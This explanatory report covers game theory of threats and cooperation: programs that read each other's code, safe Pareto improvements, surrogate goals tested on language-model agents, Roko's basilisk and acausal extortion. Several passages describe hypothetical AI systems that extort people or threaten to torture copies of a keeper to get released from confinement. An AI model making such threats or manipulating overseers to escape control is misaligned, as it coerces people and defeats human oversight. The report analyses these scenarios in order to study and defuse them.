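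The damage from such a disagreement depends on what each side stands to lose. Suppose the blackmailer sincerely believes that the target owes her $1,000, so she makes the demand no matter how he responds. If publication would cost her $1,000,000, he can pay 99.8% of the time, so they rarely clash. If it would cost her only $100, he must refuse more than nine times in ten to follow the rule.

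## Programs that read each other's source code

Refusing some threats deters a blackmailer only if she knows roughly how often her target refuses. In a *program game*, each side can find out exactly how the other decides. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. The two actions determine the payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player gains by switching to a different one.

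### Three ways to cooperate with a copy

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1.

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies have matching code, so they cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get 0 at most, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. Even Carl, who follows CDT, would submit CliqueBot if he knew that the other player had done so, because the code he submits causally affects what the other program does. Programs can therefore cooperate even if the players who submit them don't follow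 FDT.

But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that contains one extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if two communities write slightly different versions, the programs will defect against each other.

FairBot looks at what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It cooperates if and only if it can prove, in Peano Arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. With two FairBots, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains why they nevertheless cooperate:

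1. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose there is a proof of P.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. Peano Arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, it therefore also proves P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The same theorem makes the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the $5. No program can exploit FairBot as long as the axioms prove only true statements about the programs, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will too.

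A practical FairBot has to stop searching at some point. One version searches only for proofs up to a certain length and defects if it finds none. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough, but Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues, who call this version DupocBot, checked the result by computer. They also worked out what happens when it plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Two CupodBots both defect, even though each cooperates by default.

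It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program as hard to interpret as a large neural network. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a program that simulates the other program instead. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the action that program takes. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated program cooperates immediately, which takes an average of 19 levels. Each program in the chain then copies the one it simulated, so both copies cooperate. Oesterheld's program would cooperate with a program that always defected only 5% of the time, giving the defector an average payoff of 0.15 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

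### A threat game

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved which payoffs program equilibria can produce. As Cooper and colleagues state this *folk theorem*, a set of payoffs is possible if and only if some combination of strategies in the original game produces it and each player gets at least their *minimax* payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can get when the others try to keep their payoff as low as possible. The theorem also restricts which programs players may submit, so that all of them eventually halt. Programs like CliqueBot are enough to prove the theorem. Each plays its part in a chosen outcome if it recognises the other's code, and otherwise punishes the other player.

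The theorem applies to threats as well as cooperation. Suppose a target can keep his money or pay 1 to a threatener, who can leave him alone or harm him. Harming him lowers his payoff by 10 and hers by 2. They act simultaneously, so one's action can depend on the other's only through their programs. This game and its calculations are original to this report. The table gives the target's payoff first.

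| | Threatener leaves him alone | Threatener harms him |
|---|---|---|
| Target keeps his money | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| Target pays | −1, 1 | −11, −1 |

If the target and the threatener chose their actions directly, he would keep his money and she would leave him alone, since each does better that way whatever the other does. If they instead choose programs that read each other's source code, the folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which he pays. He then gets −1 and she gets 1, which are above their minimax payoffs of −10 and 0.

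The following two programs form an equilibrium in which the target pays. The threatener's program runs the target's program with the threatener's code as input, and harms the target unless the target's program pays. The target's program pays if its input is this code, and otherwise keeps the money. If the target switched to a program that refused, he would lose 10 instead of 1. The threatener already gets the highest payoff in the game, so she cannot gain by switching either.

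In another equilibrium, the target's program never pays and the threatener's program always leaves him alone, so both get 0. If she switched to a program that harmed him, she would lose 2 and still receive nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the original game has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The players can submit programs that always take the actions from that Nash equilibrium.

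The theorem even allows an equilibrium in which the target always pays and the threatener still harms him 40% of the time, for average payoffs of −5 and 0.2. Programs that read each other's source code can therefore resist threats in equilibrium, but their programmers still have to choose which equilibrium to aim for. If each programmer aims for the one they prefer, then, as at the end of a commitment race, a program that never pays meets a program that harms anyone who doesn't pay, and the target gets −10 and the threatener −2.

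Transparency also makes extortion possible in this game. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only partial information about each other, and suppose that each player can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. They prove that pure program equilibria, in which players don't choose their programs at random, then have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure Nash equilibria. This rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also rules out the equilibrium of the threat game in which the target pays.

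They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. With a library of eight programs, the prisoner's dilemma had equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% did.

In the threat game, by contrast, the result of the same process depends on the starting population. Suppose some targets never pay and the rest pay when threatened, while some threateners extort and the rest leave people alone. A target loses 10 by refusing a threat and only 1 by paying, so refusers become rarer as long as anyone extorts. Extorters also become rarer as long as more than a third of targets refuse. If there are enough refusers at the start, the extorters die out before the share of refusers falls to a third. Otherwise, extortion takes over.

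### What simulation can and cannot do

Oesterheld's 2019 program does not extend easily to three players. If it simulates both of the others, each of those simulations starts two more, and the number can grow without limit. If the chance of stopping at each level is 5%, the process has only about a 5.3% chance of ever finishing, according to Cooper and colleagues' formula.

Their own program avoids this by using random numbers to decide how many levels of simulation to run. It then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that each runs fewer levels than the program simulating it. If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can achieve essentially everything the folk theorem allows.

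Programs that learn about each other only through simulation can achieve less if they don't share random numbers. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. A pirate's program can defect at random, and the other two programs, which run their simulations independently, may not both detect this. One lawyer alone has no effect on the payoffs, so the threat of hiring lawyers is too weak to keep all three cooperating.

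Simulating programs can also sustain extortion in the threat game, despite this limitation. Cooper and colleagues prove that shared randomness is unnecessary when each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do, and every player gets more than their minimax payoff. Both conditions hold when the target pays.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which only one player can simulate the other, usually at a cost. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an AI system with her $100,000 savings. The system could earn $50,000 for her and its developer to share, or steal everything. Without simulation, she would not use the system. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate it, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the developer gains $25,000.

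In other games, the ability to simulate hurts the player who has it. Suppose Ruth chooses up or down and Carol chooses left or right, with these payoffs (Ruth's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Carol chooses left, which is better for her whatever Ruth does. Ruth therefore chooses down, so Ruth gets 2 and Carol gets 1. But if Carol knows that Ruth will simulate her, she can choose right. Ruth sees this and chooses up, so Ruth gets 1 and Carol gets 2. Carol benefits from being predictable, like the weaker driver in Dai's version of Chicken, who beats an opponent that can simulate him. Simulation can also harm both players if they can cooperate only when the simulated player can keep something private.

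Kovařík and colleagues assume that the player who simulates always gives her best reply to what she learns. Their model therefore excludes a blackmailer who simulates her victim and then carries out a threat though this leaves her worse off. But it shows why a blackmailer might want her victim to read her code. In the extortion equilibrium above, the victim pays because his program recognises hers.

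### Improving a game without predicting it

Players who can make binding agreements may still fail to agree on one of the many outcomes the folk theorem allows. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect to go straight while the other swerves will both reject any compromise. A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this disagreement by changing how the game is played so that no player is worse off, whatever would have happened without the change.

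In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to send the army to claim the desert. If both commissions send the army, the countries fight a war and get −3 each. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, they get 1 each. The parliaments cannot predict what the commissions will do.

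The parliaments can instead forbid both commissions to raise an army. Each commission may then only send its country's leader to claim the desert, or make no claim. The parliaments also tell the commissions to treat a clash between two leaders as just as bad as war. To the commissions, the new game has the same structure as the old one, so they should play it the same way. But if they would have gone to war, two leaders now make rival claims, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. All the other outcomes stay the same.

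Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one. Otherwise, the commission sends the army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be part of a program equilibrium if the original way of playing guarantees each player at least their minimax payoff.

The argument assumes that the commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, play games with the same structure in the same way, and cannot make further commitments of their own. One might object to the second assumption because labels can matter, as when people coordinate on an option just because it stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as part of the game's description.

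Other improvements require payments between the players. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of Chicken in which the players first write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already committed to actions and payments that depend on what they write, and these change the payoffs as follows.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
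|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 2 plays "concede", an option she would normally never choose. Player 1 then gets 8 and Player 2 gets 0, and Player 1 transfers 3 to her. If both write "dare", they enter a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

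The improvement makes clashes less harmful without changing either player's bargaining position or making either player less aggressive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the same idea to programs that contain their authors' original strategies. If those strategies would lead to a bad outcome and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

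### Giving the threatener a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann published the first account in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

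In the threat game, suppose the target pays nine times out of ten when threatened. On average, the threatener then gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 per threat, and the target loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. If the threatener threatens a surrogate goal instead, and still loses 2 when she carries out the threat, she still gains 0.7 but the target loses only 0.9. He is threatened and pays just as often, but is no longer harmed when he refuses.

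Baumann argues in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that adopting a surrogate goal should leave threats exactly as attractive as before. If a surrogate threat took more of the threatener's resources or succeeded less often, she would have a reason to keep threatening the original goal. She might also punish the target for adopting the surrogate goal, to discourage this, and would aim the punishment at something he really cares about. Refusing to give in on principle carries the same risk of punishment, because it also makes threateners worse off. But if surrogate threats were more profitable than ordinary ones, the target would attract more of them.

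Even if threats against the surrogate goal are as profitable as threats against the original goal, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. But a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal will then meet more refusals, and may carry out more real threats.

A surrogate goal must also not influence the agent's ordinary decisions, and a threatener must not be able to attack both it and the original goal with a single act. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur naturally, and making one harms nobody. But making a sphere is legal and killing someone is not, so a threatener might find it easier to threaten to make the sphere than to threaten to kill. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate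 goals and private information*, adds that threateners may know much better than their targets how difficult or risky each threat would be to carry out. This makes it hard to choose a surrogate goal that attracts the threats without making them more profitable.

The threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. Once she threatens to make the sphere, the agent's owner would want the agent to refuse to pay, since nothing he values is at stake. If she foresees this, she will threaten his life instead. Carl would pay nothing to prevent the sphere unless his goals had really changed. Baumann points out that a UDT agent could keep its original goals, because it would take such threats seriously if that was the best policy. Because it is updateless, it would pay real money to prevent something harmless, much as it pays Omega after the coin lands tails.

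Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods did much better, and about equally well. The first was to fine-tune the model (the now outdated GPT-3.5) to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The second used three separate prompts, which had the model check for a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary one, and respond to the rewritten version. This second method had the fewest side effects on other tasks. It also keeps the model from refusing just because the threat is harmless, since the final prompt does not include the fact that the original threat was only to burn money.

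## Roko's basilisk: a threat from an agent that cannot reach its target

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it and done too little to help create it. In a program game, the threatener and the target can read each other's code, but this AI does not exist yet and can't send its targets any message, so its threat could reach them only through their own reasoning. The name "basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument would supposedly put a reader in danger.

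### What Roko wrote and how Yudkowsky reacted

Yudkowsky deleted the post, but the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* quotes its central passage. Roko was discussing coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that would pursue what humanity would want after further moral progress. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible. Roko thought it might therefore have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would especially target people who had thought about this argument, since they had the best chance of simulating its code. Roko called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian", and concluded that nobody should build an AI with that goal. Many later accounts reversed his conclusion and presented the argument as an appeal for donations.

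Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot. He told readers not to think in enough detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to carry out their threats. He thought there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, though nobody had yet proved this formally. He then banned the topic from the site for several years.

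Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly". He said he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit in exposing people to it. The ban had the opposite of its intended effect. RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, took it as a sign that the site's users accepted the argument, though according to the Alignment Forum, most LessWrong commenters had rejected it from the start. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd* brought the argument to a wider audience. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, several users blamed Yudkowsky's censorship for leaving RationalWiki as the main source on the subject.

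### The argument step by step

Without the details about donations and Yudkowsky's proposal, the argument is:

1. Some people today can foresee a powerful future agent and can affect how soon, or how probably, it comes to exist.
2. The agent would gain if they helped.
3. They can work out how the agent will treat people who didn't help, and the agent can work out how they respond to this.
4. If they expect it to punish people who didn't help, they will help.
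5. Judged in advance, the agent therefore does better with a policy of punishing those people, even though punishment can't change what they did.
6. The agent adopts this policy, so anyone who has followed the argument has a reason to help.

The Alignment Forum restates Roko's basilisk with two agents. Alice lives first and knows the source code of Bob, who will exist later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, it seems she must pay him, although he has never contacted her.

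Only the threat is acausal. Alice's money can reach Bob, and Bob can punish her if she is still alive. If people openly built an AI to punish everyone who had refused to help build it, that would be an ordinary threat, and understanding it would not require an unusual decision theory.

Step 5 fails if Bob follows CDT, because punishing Alice would leave him worse off and could not cause her to have paid. It also fails if he follows updateful EDT and already knows whether she paid, just as Eve won't pay the driver once she is in town. Even a CDT agent that could rewrite its own code would do so only to influence later predictions, and Alice made her choice before Bob existed. So Bob has to follow something like FDT or UDT. Yudkowsky calls the lack of any incentive to carry out the threat the most blatant obstacle to the argument, but concedes that theories like his own, which recommend cooperating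 in the prisoner's dilemma, cast doubt on this obstacle.

### When the threat is worth making

Suppose that punishing one person costs the threatener *k*, and that one person's help is worth *b* to it. Let *q* be the chance that the target helps if the threatener's policy is to punish people who don't, and *n* the chance that she helps if its policy is to leave them alone. The expected values of the two policies are:

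Punish: *q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *k*

Leave alone: *n* × *b*

Punishing is therefore the better policy when

(*q* − *n*) × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *k*

The left side is the value of the extra help the policy produces, and the right side is the expected loss from carrying it out. If *b* is 100, *k* is 1 and 10% of people would help anyway, the agent gains from the policy once it raises that share above 10.9%.

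If the threatener knows that a target ignores such threats, *q* equals *n*. The left side is then zero, so the policy loses (1 − *q*) × *k*, no matter how valuable her help would be or how terrible the punishment. She can still give money to the cause for her own reasons, as long as the threatener's policy doesn't affect whether she gives.

Fear alone doesn't give the threatener a reason to punish anyone. Suppose half of all people are so frightened that they would help whether or not the agent was really going to punish those who refused. Both *q* and *n* are then 50%, so the agent gets the same help either way and would only waste resources by punishing the rest. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the threat without its having to carry it out. It would have a reason to follow through only if people could tell whether it really would. He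 thought nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to do this even on purpose, and he saw no reason why anyone would try. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, similarly says that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as simulating one.

A commenter on that post asks whether punishment could still be worthwhile if it made people only slightly more likely to cooperate. It could, if the agent loses little enough by punishing. Suppose people guess the agent's policy correctly with probability *a*, and help only if they guess that it punishes. Then *q* is *a* and *n* is 1 − *a*. If *k* is a thousandth of *b*, the policy is worthwhile once *a* is above about 50.025%.

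So the argument from human ignorance has to show that people's guesses depend on the agent's policy even less than this, or not at all. There is a good case that they don't depend on it, because people form their ideas about such an agent from forum posts and fiction, and would presumably have the same ideas whichever policy it chose. If Bob followed FDT, his graph would then have no arrow from his function to their guesses. But someone who reasons carefully about what any rational agent would do might be representing Bob's function very roughly, and FDT has no agreed way to measure such weak dependence.

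*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a downvoted LessWrong post, argues that the agent could also use fewer resources on punishment by carrying it out in only a few randomly chosen worlds. If the target would lose *d* by helping and *D* by being punished, the agent need only punish with a probability slightly above *d*/*D* for the threat to outweigh the loss from helping. The worse the punishment, the less often the agent needs to use it. But this does not make the policy worthwhile against someone who would ignore it, because *q* still equals *n*.

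*Is acausal extortion possible?* raises another doubt about ignoring the threat. Its author asks how anyone can be confident that none of their many copies will give in if every possible outcome occurs in some parallel universe. Any copies that do would give the blackmailer a positive expected gain, however small. But this gain has to exceed what the blackmailer loses by punishing the others. If *k* is a thousandth of *b* and nobody would help without the threat, more than one copy in 1,001 has to give in. If the blackmailer can tell the copies apart, it has a reason to threaten only those that would give in. If it can't, copies that refuse may be punished because others give in.

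### Committed and conflicting threateners

A threatener might also be committed to punishing people regardless of how they respond, as in the game of Chicken. Let *x* be the chance that the target will suffer the punishment if she doesn't help, and *y* the chance that some other agent will punish her equally badly if she does. Helping is the better policy only if

(*x* − *y*) × *D* > *d*

Suppose helping costs $10,000 and the punishment would be as bad for her as losing $10 billion. She should help if not helping raises her chance of punishment by more than one in a million. So even Fiona should refuse only if she is almost certain that nobody has made an unconditional commitment, or that *y* is about as large as *x*.

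*y* could be large for two reasons. Many different AIs might come to exist, and helping one would usually make its rivals less likely, so a rival could commit to punishing anyone who helped the first. A person who gave in might also attract further threats by showing that threats work on her. The opposing threats might cancel out, as in Pascal's wager, where a god who punishes unbelief competes with imaginable gods who punish belief. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* encourages the comparison by suggesting that readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* interprets the thought experiment as a form of implicit religion.

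*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that the AI would come from the same planet as its targets, perhaps within a few decades of their considering it, so they can know more about it than about an arbitrary god. An AI that rewards help with its own creation does seem more likely than one that punishes people for giving in to another AI. With the figures above, a remaining difference of more than one in a million would justify helping, so the threats would have to cancel almost exactly. But a target also needs to know which AI to help, because otherwise helping could just as easily make *y* larger than *x*.

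The post also suggests that rival AIs capable of acausal competition should be able to cooperate and make the same demand. But they would first have to agree on which of them people should help create. Agents that can agree on that without communicating might equally well agree not to make threats.

### Threats against copies

The threatener can reach its target more directly if the target might be one of its simulations. Stuart Armstrong devised a scenario in which an AI confined to a computer asks its keeper, Dave, to let it out. It threatens that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him, put them all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

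To keep the figures comparable, suppose the AI makes a million copies and demands $10,000. Carl, who follows CDT, cares only about himself and thinks he is equally likely to be any of the copies or the original. If he is a copy, refusing will cause his torture. Paying will cost him $10,000 if he is the original, but the chance of that is only about one in a million, so the expected cost is about one cent and he pays. Eve, who follows EDT, reasons the same way. The philosopher Adam Elga reached a similar conclusion about Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and so should surrender.

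Fiona also asks how her policy affects whether the AI makes the threat. If the AI can simulate her accurately, it can learn from a single copy that she refuses, and it gains nothing by torturing any of the copies. Yudkowsky said in response to Armstrong's scenario that he would always press the reset button, so an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would gain nothing by threatening him. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI could base its decision to torture the copies on an earlier simulation, in which case the reset would come too late to stop it. This doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's deterrent, which depends on the AI's prediction of what he will do.

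The calculation changes if the AI would make the copies and punish refusal regardless of what it predicted. A UDT agent cares about its copies as much as itself, so it would then count a million tortures against the policy of refusing. It would pay the $10,000, but might still refuse to release an AI that it expected to do even more harm.

The table compares the theories when the threatener predicts its target accurately and threatens only people who would give in. Giving in harms the target much less than the punishment would.

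| Theory | Would it punish people for past choices? | As a target in Roko's version | As a target who may be a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | Helps if sure enough that the agent will punish | Gives in |
| Updateful EDT | No, once it knows who helped | Ignores the threat unless it has already worked out that the agent will punish | Gives in |
| FDT | Yes, if enough help depends on its policy | Ignores the threat | Refuses |
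| UDT | Yes, if enough help depends on its policy | Ignores the threat | Refuses |

In Roko's version, Carl treats the agent's policy as fixed. If he thinks it will punish people who didn't help, he will expect helping to cause it to spare him. The threatener needs a theory such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, but the target does not, although *Slate* claimed that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who accepted the theories behind it. A follower of CDT who believes that the threatener follows such a theory is an easier target than Fiona.

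In Roko's version, Eve has received no letter or demand, so she may not yet know the agent's policy. Refusing would then be evidence that an accurate predictor had not thought her worth threatening, so she refuses, much as she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But if she first works out that the agent will punish her, she updates on this and helps. Yudkowsky's advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail would therefore protect her as a blindfold would in the transparent Newcomb problem. Fiona doesn't need this protection if she can keep her calculations about the agent from changing how she ranks her own policies.

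Simulating people long after their deaths would be harder than copying Dave. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a hypothetical AI that searches the internet for people who had considered the threat and defied it, or simulates roughly average minds having the same thoughts. But the rougher a copy is, the less its choice reveals about the original person's choice, and the less reason that person has to think she might be the copy.

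People could also use simulations to defend themselves. One LessWrong commenter proposed committing to ask any future friendly superintelligence to simulate the moment of the threat many more times than the confined AI could, and to reward every copy that refused. Even Carl would have a reason to refuse if he expected someone to carry out the plan. A related idea, which *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces to Rolf Nelson in 2007, is to use simulations to persuade a hostile AI to spare humanity. Nate Soares has argued against relying on decision theory to save us in this way.

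### Acausal norms and threats between AIs

Since 2010, some writers have moved from threats by a single agent to what many distant agents might agree on. Critch (2023) argues in *Acausal normalcy* that such agents would seldom need to simulate each other, because proofs about what the others would accept take much less computation. He also expects them to care more about norms that many agents can accept than about trades between pairs of agents. They could enforce a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do with an embargo.

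Critch's mathematical tool is Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let N be the statement that everyone follows some norm, and let □N mean that N is provable. Suppose the agents are built so that the following condition provably holds:

□(□N → N) → N

That is, they follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of its being followed would make it true. They then do follow it:

1. If N is true, so is □N → N, because a true statement follows from anything.
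2. This reasoning is itself provable, so if N is provable, □N → N is provable too.
3. By the condition, N is then true. This establishes □N → N.
4. Since steps 1 to 3 are a proof of □N → N, that statement is provable.
5. By the condition, N is true.

Agents can therefore reach an agreement without endlessly simulating each other. But N could also be the statement that threateners punish those who refuse and their targets give in. Like the folk theorem for programs, the lemma doesn't single out good norms over bad ones.

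Critch has a separate reason for expecting good norms. Cells, people and countries all depend on boundaries, so he thinks many civilisations would agree that nobody should cross another's boundary without consent. He leaves the full argument to later work, and strongly suspects that AI systems would not follow such norms automatically. A reader doubts that an agent that knew it was all-powerful would be interested in acausal cooperation. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the norms might protect only agents that can take part in acausal reasoning, which could exclude humans.

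*Worrying less about acausal extortion* uses Critch's picture to reassure people distressed by Roko's argument. About once a month, a new LessWrong user writes to say they are worried about it or something similar. Raemon says that if humans can interact with distant superintelligences at all, they probably face many of them, like a child in a room full of adults who have laws and obligations to each other. He thinks it more likely that humans can't take part yet, and says he knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion. A commenter agrees that such threats probably don't work on humans, but worries about what will happen once AIs exist, because the argument from human ignorance won't apply to them.

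The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has worked more on conflict between AIs in general than on acausal threats. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) recommends safe Pareto improvements as an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict. The main danger it identifies is that AIs, or the people overseeing them, will first lock in commitments that rule out such improvements. CLR notes that Yudkowsky independently considered something similar to surrogate goals, which are meant to redirect threats towards something harmless. For a surrogate goal to redirect an acausal threat, the threatener would have to be able to work out the goal from a distance, so this defence would suit AIs that can prove things about each other better than it would suit humans.
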